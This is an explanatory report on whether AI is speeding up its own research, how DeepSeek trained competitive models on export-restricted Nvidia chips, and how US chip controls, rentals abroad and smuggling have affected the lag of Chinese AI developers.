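In 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that searches for better algorithms, found improvements that cut the training time of a language model by 1%. A controlled trial from the same year found that AI tools reduced the productivity of experienced open-source programmers. The laboratories' figures for 2026 are much larger. Cunningham and colleagues collected several of them:

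| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Anthropic staff's own estimate of the gain from Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | about 4x productivity |
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day, 2024 to spring 2026 | about 8x |
| Comparison of Mythos Preview with human researchers on research decisions at Anthropic | AI did better 64% of the time, up from 50% for 2025 models |
| Share of OpenAI's research compute that runs coding models for its own staff, six months to July 2026 | 100-fold increase |
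| METR's survey of technical workers, early 2026 | 1.4x–2x, self-reported |

None of these measures how much faster algorithms improve. People can misjudge their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think the 4x figure is very likely too high. An engineer who merges eight times as much code has not necessarily made eight times as much progress, especially if the code is longer or matters less. OpenAI gave the growth of a share without its level, and a hundredfold increase could mean going from 0.1% to 10% of research compute. (Those chips can't run experiments at the same time, so AI labour also uses up the resource that experiments need.)

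Anthropic has since sorted its model R&D into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how automated each one is. This comes closer to what Tadepalli's model requires. But the company published only totals, so outsiders can't tell which tasks remain with humans or whether those are the tasks that delay the rest.

Cunningham and colleagues judge whether the speed-up could sustain itself by multiplying three quantities: how much algorithms improve with more research effort, how much capability rises when algorithms improve, and how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable. The speed-up sustains itself if the product is above 1. They set the first quantity at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both grew about threefold a year. The second is about 6.5 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The third must therefore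 exceed 1/6.5, which means that each extra point on the index (the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8) has to make research about 15% more productive.

They estimate the actual figure at 9% per point by spreading the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Since the fourfold gain is probably exaggerated, they conclude that AI progress was not sustaining its own acceleration over that period.

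The margin is smaller than it looks. The staff were describing Mythos Preview rather than Opus 4.8, so 16 points may be the wrong distance to use. An average also does not show recent changes. If the whole gain came from the last nine points, the figure would be 15%. The threshold depends on the rate of algorithmic progress. If that rate were 10x a year instead of 3x, with research inputs growing as before, the threshold would fall to about 7%, so 9% would exceed it. However, productivity per person overstates research output because staff are only one of the inputs.

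Even a real acceleration could be brief if AI is good at improving only some parts of the work. Suppose that training consists of two steps that each take half of the compute, and AI systems improve one until it needs almost no compute. Total compute falls by about half, but it can't fall much further because the other step still needs as much as before. Tuning software to the chips has a similar limit. It is easy to automate because a computer can check the result immediately, whereas improvements to the architecture are harder to check. Results in the system cards that developers publish with their models are similarly uneven. The models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but they often fail at complicated debugging.

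In a note on the paper, METR researchers Whitfill and Tom Cunningham write that they don't find the evidence for any of the possible bottlenecks overwhelming, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The question would be hard to settle yet from the laboratories' figures, because research effort can only be measured roughly. If AI has made research staff four times as productive and experiment compute has stayed fixed, research effort is up 1.6x with an elasticity of 0.5 and 2.25x with an elasticity of 2. Those increases would be hard to tell apart, although research effort has a ceiling of 2x in the first case and none in the second.

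## How did DeepSeek build competitive models with restricted chips?

DeepSeek, which grew out of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, released the language model V3 in December 2024. In the company's own tests, V3 performed about as well as the leading American models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that performed close to OpenAI's o1. It trained both on H800s, chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with US export rules, and estimated that training V3 cost $5.6 million. Nvidia's share price fell by about 17% in the week after R1 came out, and many people concluded that clever methods could replace chips.

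This is evidence about catch-up progress, and it is unusually detailed because DeepSeek published its methods and released the models themselves.

### What the H800 lacked

The first US rules, from October 2022, restricted a chip if it was very fast at arithmetic and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second (GB/s) or more. The H100 exceeded both limits, and Nvidia designed the H800 to stay under the data-exchange limit. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek's own account of its hardware, reports that H800s in the same server exchange data at 400 GB/s, compared with 900 for H100s. The H800 is also slower at 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulations but not for language models. It is as fast as an H100 at the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses.

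In October 2023, the US government dropped the link-speed test and banned the H800 too. Amodei wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) that DeepSeek's H800s probably reached China before then. V3 therefore shows what a developer can do with fast chips and slow connections. It is much weaker evidence of what a developer can do with the far slower chips that Nvidia could still sell to China after 2023.

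The connections between chips matter because a large model doesn't fit on one chip. V3 has 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 GB even at one byte each, while an H800 has only 80 GB of memory. The chips have to keep exchanging intermediate results, and they sit idle when the data arrive late.

### Fewer calculations and less waiting

V3 reduces computation most through mixture of experts. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks called experts, plus one more that processes every token. For each token, the model uses only the 8 experts that score highest, so only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters are active. All the experts still have to be in memory, though, and traffic between chips increases because a token's experts may be on different servers.

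DeepSeek reduced traffic between servers by changing the model. It divided the experts among eight servers of eight chips each and allowed each token to use experts in at most four of those servers. In practice, the links inside an H800 server carry about 160 GB/s each way, while each network card between servers carries about 40 GB/s. A token that needs three experts in the same server crosses the slower network once, and the internal links then pass it to the right chips. The four-server limit halves the worst-case traffic on the slower network but slightly narrows the choice of experts.

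Even so, moving tokens to their experts took about as long as the calculations did. DeepSeek used a schedule it calls DualPipe to have the chips work on one batch of data while another was in transit. Perfect overlap would halve the training time. But managing the traffic occupied up to 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800 that could otherwise have been calculating. During training, DeepSeek also avoided splitting single matrix multiplications across chips, a common technique that needs very fast links.

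DeepSeek also saved memory and computing time by using 8-bit numbers in training. Developers usually train with 16-bit numbers, which take twice the memory, and switching to 8-bit can double a chip's peak speed. But 8-bit numbers are much less precise, so rounding errors can build up over a long run. To limit these errors, DeepSeek gave each small group of numbers its own scaling factor (one for every 128 values passing through the network), so that an unusually large value reduces precision only within its own group. It also added up the results at higher precision, because the H800's fast circuits drop some digits. In tests, accuracy fell by less than 0.25% compared with 16-bit training. According to Zhao and colleagues, no developer of an open large model had trained this way before. The 8-bit format also halved the data that chips had to send when passing tokens to their experts.

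Multi-head latent attention saves memory when the model is running. A language model stores numbers called keys and values for every token it has processed, so it doesn't have to compute them again. This cache grows with the length of the text, and reading it from memory often takes longer than the calculations do. V3 stores a compressed version that takes 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. For a text of 100,000 tokens, that's 7 GB instead of 52 GB, so one chip can hold several long conversations instead of just one.

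V3 also predicts an extra token ahead and then checks it. The prediction is right 80% to 90% of the time, which makes generation about 1.8 times as fast.

Slow connections remained a handicap for generation. Zhao and colleagues calculate the best possible speed for a system in which each chip holds one expert and processes 32 tokens at a time. Each token goes to nine experts as about 7,000 numbers, with one byte per number on the way out and two on the way back. Over a network card with a nominal speed of 50 GB/s, this takes

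3 × 32 × 9 × 7,000 bytes / 50 GB/s ≈ 121 microseconds

With two overlapping batches and 61 layers, the total comes to 14.8 milliseconds per token, or about 67 tokens a second. With the 900 GB/s links of Nvidia's newer GB200 systems, the same calculation gives about 1,200 tokens a second. Both figures are calculated, and real systems are slower. The gap between the two matters most for reasoning models, because they write long answers and generate huge numbers of attempts during reinforcement learning.

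Only some of these methods are responses to the export rules. The limit of four servers and the overlapping batches compensate for slow links, although they would help on other hardware too. Mixture of experts, compressed caches and 8-bit arithmetic save resources on any chip, but mixture of experts makes slow links more of a problem.

### A tenth of Llama's compute

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is the usual comparison because it was also an open model and Meta published the details. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it is a standard dense Transformer, meaning that every token uses every parameter. The usual formula for training compute, 6 × parameters used per token × tokens, gives these results:

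| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters used per token | 37 billion | 405 billion |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 15.6 trillion |
| Training compute | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Chip-hours | 2.788 million (H800) | 30.84 million (H100) |
| Average speed per chip | about 330 trillion FLOP a second | about 340 trillion FLOP a second |

V3 took between a tenth and a twelfth of Llama's compute. Zhao and colleagues count 250 billion operations per token for V3, compared with 222 billion from the formula, because they include the work of relating tokens to one another. Their count would raise V3's total to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Outsiders can check the number of parameters, but they have to rely on DeepSeek for the number of tokens and chip-hours. The reported figures are at least consistent with each other, since they imply a speed well within an H800's limits.

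The last row of the table, compute divided by chip-hours, shows that the two developers got almost the same speed out of each chip. Nearly all of the elevenfold difference in chip-hours therefore comes from V3 needing fewer calculations. DeepSeek's chips were not well ahead even though its 8-bit arithmetic can be twice as fast as the 16-bit arithmetic Meta used. Its engineering seems to have made up for the slow links and the difficulty of running a mixture of experts.

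However, the comparison with Llama makes V3 look more exceptional than it was. Meta deliberately chose a conventional design and credits its model's improvement over Llama 2 mainly to better data and larger scale. The elevenfold saving over five months would be about 350x a year if it were a rate of algorithmic progress, but most of it reflects a difference between two companies, as with Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The French developer Mistral had already released strong mixture-of-experts models by then, and Meta could have built one.

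### What the $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek estimated its training cost at $5.576 million by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Pre-training took 2.664 million of those hours, extending the model to longer texts took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips, and *LLMs4All* (2025), a survey of language models, puts the training period at 55 days. The survey also cites estimates of $50 million to $100 million for training GPT-4.

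Heise's *DeepSeek* and Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* point out that DeepSeek itself wrote that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. It also leaves out salaries and the cost of buying the hardware. At Amodei's rough estimate of $1 billion for 50,000 chips, or $20,000 each, the 2,048 chips for V3 would have cost about $40 million.

Some of the omitted experiments were large. DeepSeek tested its methods thoroughly on small models and briefly on larger ones, then combined them in a single full run. For 8-bit training, the larger test model had about 230 billion parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on roughly 0.9 trillion tokens. If it used 21 billion parameters per token, as the similar DeepSeek-V2 did, one such run took about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP. That is 3% of the compute used for V3's final run and a third of that used for GPT-3.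 The comparison required one run in each number format. If final runs were 10% of DeepSeek's research compute, as Epoch AI estimates they were at OpenAI, the programme would have cost about $56 million at the same rental price. There is no public figure for DeepSeek's actual share.

The 5,000 hours of post-training also understate the computing behind V3's reasoning. *deepseek v3*, on Simon Willison's Weblog, quotes DeepSeek's explanation that V3 learned some of its reasoning by distillation from models in the R1 series. The $5.6 million doesn't include the expensive training that taught those models to reason.

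The figure is still valid as the marginal cost of one successful run, but much of the public compared it with the total budgets of American companies. A fairer comparison is with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which cost "a few $10M's" to train, according to Amodei, whose company built it.

### How R1 learned to reason

To make R1, DeepSeek took V3's base model and trained it by reinforcement learning on problems with answers that a program can check, such as mathematics and coding tasks. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, and training compares each answer's score with the rest of the group:

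advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group

If one of four answers is correct and scores 1 while the others score 0, the correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the steps in the correct answer more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. Earlier methods usually trained a second model, often as large as the first, to predict how well an answer would score. Using the group average instead saves the memory and compute that the second model would need.

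If all four answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, so the base model must already be fairly capable. DeepSeek first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, without any worked examples of reasoning. Its score on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its reasoning was hard to follow and mixed languages, so for R1 DeepSeek added a small set of readable examples and further rounds of training.

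DeepSeek published R1's training cost in *Nature* in September 2025. R1-Zero took 101,000 H800-hours, R1 another 41,000, and preparing data 5,000, for a total of $294,000 at $2 an hour. That is about 5% of the cost of V3, R1's starting point, and again leaves out unsuccessful experiments. The low cost fits Amodei's view, written eight months earlier, that producing R1 from V3 was probably very cheap because reasoning training was so new that a small amount of compute brought large gains. He expected this to be temporary, with several companies able to build good reasoning models until everyone had scaled up.

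### How many chips did DeepSeek have?

The analysis firm SemiAnalysis reported in January 2025 that DeepSeek had about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, a mix of H100s, H800s and H20s. If that is right, the cluster that trained V3 was about 4% of the company's hardware. Amodei used the estimate to argue that DeepSeek had perhaps a third to a half as many chips as the major American developers, but stressed that nobody could be certain it was true. He also corrected his earlier statements that all 50,000 were H100s. Since US rules had banned H100s from China from the start, any that DeepSeek had must have been smuggled. Nvidia said that DeepSeek's work fully complied with the export rules.

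DeepSeek has never confirmed how many chips it has. High-Flyer had built a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100s, an older chip, before the US restricted them, and DeepSeek acknowledged in material accompanying the *Nature* paper that it had used A100s for early experiments on smaller models. For V3, Zhao and colleagues write that the network design could have connected 16,384 chips, but "policy and regulatory constraints" kept it to just over 2,000. This doesn't rule out a much larger total, because a company may own many chips of different types in different places, with some in use serving customers, and still be unable to assemble 16,000 matching ones for a single training run.

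### What the episode says about chips

Some commentators thought the restrictions had backfired. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls may be accelerating China's progress, because engineers who can't get enough chips learn to use them more efficiently. V3's careful handling of slow links is an example. But the largest saving came from mixture of experts, which Mistral had adopted without facing such restrictions, and nobody knows what DeepSeek's engineers would have achieved with 16,000 H100s.

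Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) called chip controls futile in *Whack-a-Chip*, a month before V3 came out. Their main example is Hunyuan-Large, a mixture-of-experts model that the Chinese company Tencent says it trained on H20s, which were legal to export at the time. They also found that Tencent had used restricted A100s and H100s for other models, and describe how Chinese companies get such chips by stockpiling, smuggling or renting them through cloud services.

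The H20 is a better test of weak hardware than the H800. Gupta and colleagues put its performance at three-quarters of the H100's, but by Nvidia's specifications it has only about 15% of the H100's speed in the 16-bit arithmetic that Tencent used. A training run would therefore need six or seven times as many H20s as H100s to finish in the same time. Tencent's success shows that a company with enough money can do this for a model the size of Hunyuan-Large. But Gupta and colleagues compared that model with open models such as Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V2, not with the best closed ones, so Tencent was also catching up. Their two arguments are also in tension, because if good software made weak chips sufficient, companies would have little reason to go to such trouble to get strong ones.

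Amodei argued that V3 was roughly what anyone should have expected. He estimated that the cost of a given level of performance falls 4x a year, so a model as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet should have become 3 to 4 times cheaper by the time V3 appeared. He also judged V3 to be worse than Sonnet by about a factor of 2 in compute, so a model of V3's quality should have been about 8 times cheaper. If Sonnet's cost of "a few $10M's" means $20 million to $50 million, V3 cost 4 to 9 times less.

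Amodei's calculation allows almost a full year for costs to fall, but he dates the two training runs seven to ten months apart. Over that period, the expected saving is only 4.5x to 6x, or about 4x to 5x with algorithmic progress of 3x a year and 8x to 14x with Ho's 10x a year. V3 is consistent with the trend at all of these rates, partly because both its saving and the trend are so uncertain. Amodei had an interest in reaching this conclusion, since he runs a competitor of DeepSeek and was arguing for stricter export controls, but it doesn't depend on his assumption of 4x a year.

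In January 2025, Lennart Heim applied the performance effect, which he had described with Pilz and Brown, to DeepSeek. If DeepSeek's methods work for everyone, companies with more chips can use them to train stronger models and stay ahead. Amodei expected American developers to do this with any of the methods they hadn't already discovered. According to Interconnects, only three to five other laboratories had done this kind of optimisation well, which suggests that some leading laboratories had little to learn. Mixture of experts also appears to save a larger fraction of compute in larger runs, so copying it would help the best-supplied companies most, though they would gain least from the tricks for slow links.

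Distillation from American models might explain part of DeepSeek's success. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models, which OpenAI's terms of service forbid. DeepSeek said in the *Nature* material that V3's pre-training data came from ordinary web pages and e-books, some of which contained answers written by OpenAI's models. It said it had not included those answers on purpose. Amodei took no position on the reports.

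Distillation is a weaker explanation for R1 than it may seem. OpenAI didn't show users o1's full reasoning, so DeepSeek couldn't have copied it directly, and R1-Zero improved by practicing on problems that a program graded. V3 is harder to judge. Training on good answers from a stronger model would have taken almost no extra chip-hours and could have improved V3's scores, but it wouldn't explain how DeepSeek trained a model of that size with so little hardware.

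DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a July 2024 interview that the company's problem had never been money but the bans on advanced chips. He also estimated that the best Chinese developers needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result, with a factor of two coming from model design and training and another factor of two from data. By his account, DeepSeek was both short of chips and behind on algorithms. Amodei disputed the chip shortage, writing that DeepSeek was not substantially more constrained than American companies. His claim is hard to reconcile with what Zhao and colleagues later wrote about their cluster, although he was counting all of DeepSeek's chips and they were describing only one installation.

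### What V3.2 and V4 made cheaper

Since V3, DeepSeek has concentrated on long texts. In an ordinary Transformer, the attention step compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work in that step. V3.2, released in December 2025, uses a small component that needs little computation to score all the earlier tokens, then runs the full attention calculation on only the 2,048 most relevant. The work of scoring still grows with the square of the text's length, but the attention calculation grows only in proportion to it.

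The next generation goes further, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on two models called V4-Pro and V4-Flash. Some of their layers merge the stored keys and values of neighbouring tokens into one entry and then select the most relevant entries. Others merge many more tokens at a time, which leaves so few entries that the model can use them all. For a text of a million tokens, the savings compared with V3.2 are large:

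| | V4-Pro | V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, total | 1.6 trillion | 284 billion |
| Parameters used per token | 49 billion | 13 billion |
| Compute per generated token, relative to V3.2 | 27% | 10% |
| Size of the cache, relative to V3.2 | 10% | 7% |

Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* adds that the cache is about 2% of the size it would be in a common design where groups of attention heads share keys and values. If arithmetic were the only limit, the same chips could generate nearly four times as many tokens with V4-Pro as with V3.2 at that length. For short texts, the saving must be much smaller or absent, since V4-Pro uses about a third more parameters per token. DeepSeek also stores most of the experts' parameters as 4-bit numbers, which saves memory now but will speed up the arithmetic only on future chips that can exploit it.

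Total pre-training compute was about three times higher for V4-Pro than for V3. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, which comes to 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual formula. If DeepSeek had followed the trend for the largest training runs, about 5x a year, its compute would have grown roughly tenfold over the same period. V4-Flash took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a quarter less than V3. In DeepSeek's own tests, Flash's base model beats V3.2's on most benchmarks, which is a sign of progress in methods or data.

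The figure for V4-Pro is about 2% of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, but it leaves out post-training, which has become a larger part of the work. DeepSeek reported that V3.2's post-training took more than 10% as much compute as its pre-training, compared with about 5% for R1. Amodei had predicted this increase. For V4, DeepSeek trained a separate specialist model for each area, such as mathematics or coding, and then distilled them all into one model. During distillation, the combined model writes its own answers and learns to match the specialists' predictions for them.

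DeepSeek has been fairly open about how a lack of compute still limits its models. Its V3.2 report says that the model has less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it was trained with less compute, and that the company planned to fix this with more pre-training. The V4 report compares V4-Pro with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and puts its reasoning about three to six months behind the best models. DeepSeek closed part of the gap by using more compute at inference.

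V4-Pro still trails Gemini 3.1 Pro on tests of knowledge, though the gap has narrowed. The smaller V4-Flash comes close to V4-Pro on reasoning when it has more time to think, but it does worse on knowledge, which DeepSeek attributes to its size.

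## What have chip restrictions done to Chinese AI progress?

Chinese developers have far less compute than their American rivals, partly because of US export controls, yet their best models trail by only about half a year. The lag is short partly because the controls had gaps. For years, a Chinese company could rent abroad the chips it couldn't import. The US government restricted such rentals only in November 2026, so the toughest version of its policy has hardly had time to work. Nearly all the evidence is about catching up, because Chinese developers have mostly been matching what American models could already do.

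### What each rule closed and left open

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first restricted advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them in October 2022. Chinese companies could still buy the H800, which DeepSeek used for V3, until BIS banned it in October 2023. The 2023 rules also stopped them from ordering chips through overseas affiliates, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. BIS said it wanted to limit China's ability to buy or make advanced chips.

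Chinese companies could still rent chips located abroad. The 2023 rules banned exports to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. But as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains, the rules didn't expressly mention foreign data centres that keep the chips and sell computing time. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS guidance that such services fall outside the export rules because the provider ships nothing to the customer. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became some of the largest importers of AI chips.

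In December 2024, BIS added controls on more chipmaking equipment and on high-bandwidth memory (Covington, *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing*, 2024). High-bandwidth memory is the fast memory that sits next to an AI processor and feeds it data, so the rule mainly affected China's ability to build its own AI chips.

In 2025, the US government blocked sales of the H20, the weaker chip that Tencent had used for Hunyuan-Large, then allowed them again in July, according to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*. A month later, the Chinese government warned companies not to buy it. Since January 2026, exporters have been able to apply for licences to sell China the H200, which the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, rates as almost six times as powerful as the H20. The Chinese government in effect blocked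 these imports to push companies towards domestic chips.

The rule on renting took effect on 19 November 2026, amid a scandal over the diversion of Nvidia chips to China. BIS (2026) said the rule would bring remote access into line with the existing controls on shipping chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence if they know the data centre will provide "significant" compute to companies whose headquarters or parent company is in China. Data centres that already provide it have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, unless the buyer's headquarters are in the United States.

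"Significant" means more than about 760 H100s' worth of computing power in one data centre or several linked ones. If each chip ran as fast as DeepSeek's did for V3, a cluster just under that limit would take about five months to train V3 and about fifteen to pre-train V4-Pro. Unlicensed rentals are therefore still enough for experiments and small models, but hardly enough for a new flagship model.

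| Date | What the US restricted or allowed | Main routes still open |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted the fastest chips and the tools to make them | H800s, renting abroad, smuggling |
| October 2023 | Restricted H800s and orders through affiliates | H20s, renting abroad, smuggling |
| December 2024 | Restricted high-bandwidth memory and more tools | H20s, renting abroad, smuggling |
| 2025 | Blocked H20s, then allowed them from July | Renting abroad, smuggling, H20s under licence |
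| January 2026 | Allowed applications to export H200s | Renting abroad, smuggling, H200s if China permits |
| November 2026 | Restricted large rentals abroad | Small rentals, data centres in the US, smuggling |

The rule in the last row does not cover data centres on American soil, so a Chinese company can apparently still rent a large cluster in Virginia. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* predicts that BIS will clarify this. The rule also exempts compute used only to recommend content, which could matter a lot for ByteDance, TikTok's owner. BIS will decide licence applications case by case and hasn't published any criteria, so the rule could amount to anything from a near-total ban to a formality.

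### Where China's compute comes from

Estimates of China's compute are rough, partly because smugglers hide what they do. The Institute for Progress estimates that chips rented abroad make up nearly a quarter of the supply and smuggled chips another fifth, according to an *Economist* article in Hindustan Times. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, an article on the Russian technology site ServerNews, reports that the institute put the total in late 2026 at the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s, about 1 million of them rented. Before the new rule, the institute expected the total to reach 8.8 million in 2027, with 2.8 million rented.

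Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) used indictments and press investigations to estimate chip smuggling up to the end of 2025. Documented cases alone add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and because many smugglers go undetected, the median estimate is more than twice as high. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up compute from purchases, domestic production, smuggling and rentals. ChinaTalk revised its model in November.

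| Estimate | China's total, in H100-equivalents | Rented abroad | Smuggled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, end of 2025 | about 2 million (implied) | – | 660,000, or about a third (90% interval 290,000 to 1.6 million) |
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | 2.8 million (90% interval 1.8 to 4.8 million) | over a third | – |
| Institute for Progress, late 2026 | 4.6 million | nearly a quarter | a fifth |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | – | about a fifth | – |

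The estimates differ in date and method, so the falling percentages don't show that either route was shrinking. But if the institute's figures are about right, over 40% of China's compute came through routes that the controls didn't cover or failed to stop.

Rented chips also matter more for training than their share suggests, because they are newer and sit in larger clusters. When ChinaTalk counted only compute suitable for training the most advanced models, rentals rose to a third of the total, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. It cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, that found signs that six leading models from four Chinese developers were trained on Blackwell chips, Nvidia's generation after the H100. Chinese companies can get these chips only by renting or smuggling them. The White House has said that Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, trained its Kimi K3 model on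 Blackwell chips in Thailand, according to Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*. China's embassy called the accusations entirely unfounded.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

The most common estimate is that China's best AI models are six to seven months behind American ones. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* explains that they score about as well across dozens of tests as American models did six and a half months earlier. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, traces the figure to the Institute for Progress's analysis of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. The figures from Epoch AI, the institute and the journalists who quote them are therefore not independent.

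Other comparisons measure different things. In March 2026, the best American model had 1,503 points on Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and choose the better one, and the best Chinese model had 1,464. By the usual formula for such ratings, people would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. Commentators describe the gap as 2.7%, but that percentage means little because the scale has no natural zero. A joint US–UK government assessment found Kimi K3 significantly below the newest American models in cyber skills. DeepSeek estimated that its V4-Pro was three to six months behind in reasoning.

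Chinese models seem closest to American models on everyday questions and further behind on at least some difficult skills. A model trained on another model's answers can do better on familiar tests than on new tasks, which would make the lag look shorter than it is. The comparisons generally use released models, so they exclude any that American companies have not released.

Epoch AI found that the gap stayed fairly steady up to April 2026, both for Chinese models and for open models, many of which are Chinese. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) warned in November that Chinese models might later fall up to nine months behind.

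### Why a large hardware gap produces a short lag

The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much compute for training AI as China. Progress at the frontier is so fast that even a 16-fold gap takes only about a year to cross. Chinese developers therefore don't need extraordinary algorithms to stay within seven months of the frontier.

Suppose the leader has R times as much compute as the follower, both use equally good methods, and effective compute grows by a factor of g each year for both. The follower then reaches the leader's present level after

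lag in years = log R / log g

At the earlier round rates of 4x a year for hardware and 3x for efficiency, g is 12. With Anson Ho's 10x for efficiency, it is 40. The lag then depends on the compute gap as follows:

| Leader's advantage in compute | Lag if g = 12 | Lag if g = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 6x | 9 months | 6 months |
| 12x | 12 months | 8 months |
| 16x | 13 months | 9 months |

If the ratio of US to Chinese compute stays constant, so does China's lag, however large the ratio. That fits Epoch AI's guess that the capability gap hasn't changed much because the compute gap hasn't either. This relationship also means that a lag of several months is compatible with both a real hardware limit and very good Chinese research.

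The Institute for Progress also arrived at the 13-month lag in the bottom row. According to Heffernan, it concluded that distillation from American models offsets roughly half of this lag, leaving the measured six and a half months. With g at 12, halving the lag reduces the gap in effective compute from about sixteenfold to about fourfold, so distillation would have to make Chinese compute about four times as effective. Epoch AI considers a several-fold gain from distillation plausible, but not a tenfold one. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude models, and researchers needed only about 4 billion to pass on much of R1's reasoning to smaller models. However, the smallest of these, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 34% on a test of graduate-level science, compared with R1's 72%.

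But the 13 months is a calculated figure, and other reasonable inputs imply a smaller role for distillation. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, compares all the compute in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including rentals, and puts the gap at only about 6x. With g at 40, a 6x gap implies a lag of six months without any distillation. Which ratio is more relevant depends on what share of its compute each country uses for frontier models.

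Chinese developers also benefit from following American companies. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow at all. They can copy proven methods, buy the same practice environments for reinforcement learning, and perhaps steal secrets. But a developer that understood a rival's methods on the day of release might still need three months to train its own model.

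tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate what China can do with its own compute, talent and data from what depends on American chips and models. The measured lag of Chinese models combines the two, so it doesn't show how quickly China could advance the frontier by itself.

The same formula helps with forecasts of the new rule's effects. ChinaTalk estimates that each further tenth of China's rented compute that the rule stops would delay China's compute for frontier work by a little over a month by the end of 2028. The six-month delay in its article's title would thus require stopping about half of the rented compute. The resulting delay in capability can be shorter than the delay in compute. Removing all 2.8 million rented H100-equivalents from the Institute for Progress's forecast for 2027 would put China's supply, which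 was on course to nearly double in a year, about seven months behind schedule. But if its developers' methods keep improving threefold a year, they would need only two to three extra months to reach a given level of effective compute. The delay would be longer if a lack of chips for experiments also slowed their research.

### What developers reported in November 2026

The most specific claims about delays come from a Reuters story of 26 November, published in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but had not done so. The company had still hoped to finish it by the end of the year, but a source said the new rule could delay the launch to the first quarter of 2027 or later. In the meantime, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which builds on a much smaller existing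 model.

Moonshot expects its usual six months between major releases to grow to twelve or more if it loses all its overseas compute. A longer account of the same story, etnet's *【ＡＩ】路透：智譜、月之暗面或推遲發布旗艦模型，因美設芯片限制及防蒸餾措施* (2026), adds that Moonshot prefers to rent abroad and couldn't find enough capacity in China to replace what it would lose. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might be delayed until around mid-2027. Moonshot has been renting more in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers about training on their processors.

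DeepSeek has limited its chatbot since mid-November, for example by capping the length of documents it will read. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report in *Hindustan Times*, the company was moving chips from serving users to training.

| Report | Who it comes from | Cause they gave |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai missed its November date for GLM-5.5 | Two unnamed people | Partly safeguards against distillation (one of the two) |
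| GLM-5.5 may slip into 2027 | One unnamed person | The new rule |
| Moonshot's release interval may double | Unnamed | Complete loss of overseas compute |
| DeepSeek limits its chatbot | Visible to users, but unnamed people explained why | Priority for training |
| Tencent will train its Hunyuan models more slowly | Its president, Martin Lau, to analysts | Tighter chip supply |
| Alibaba's shortage may worsen for two years | Its chief executive, Eddie Wu | Too little computing power |

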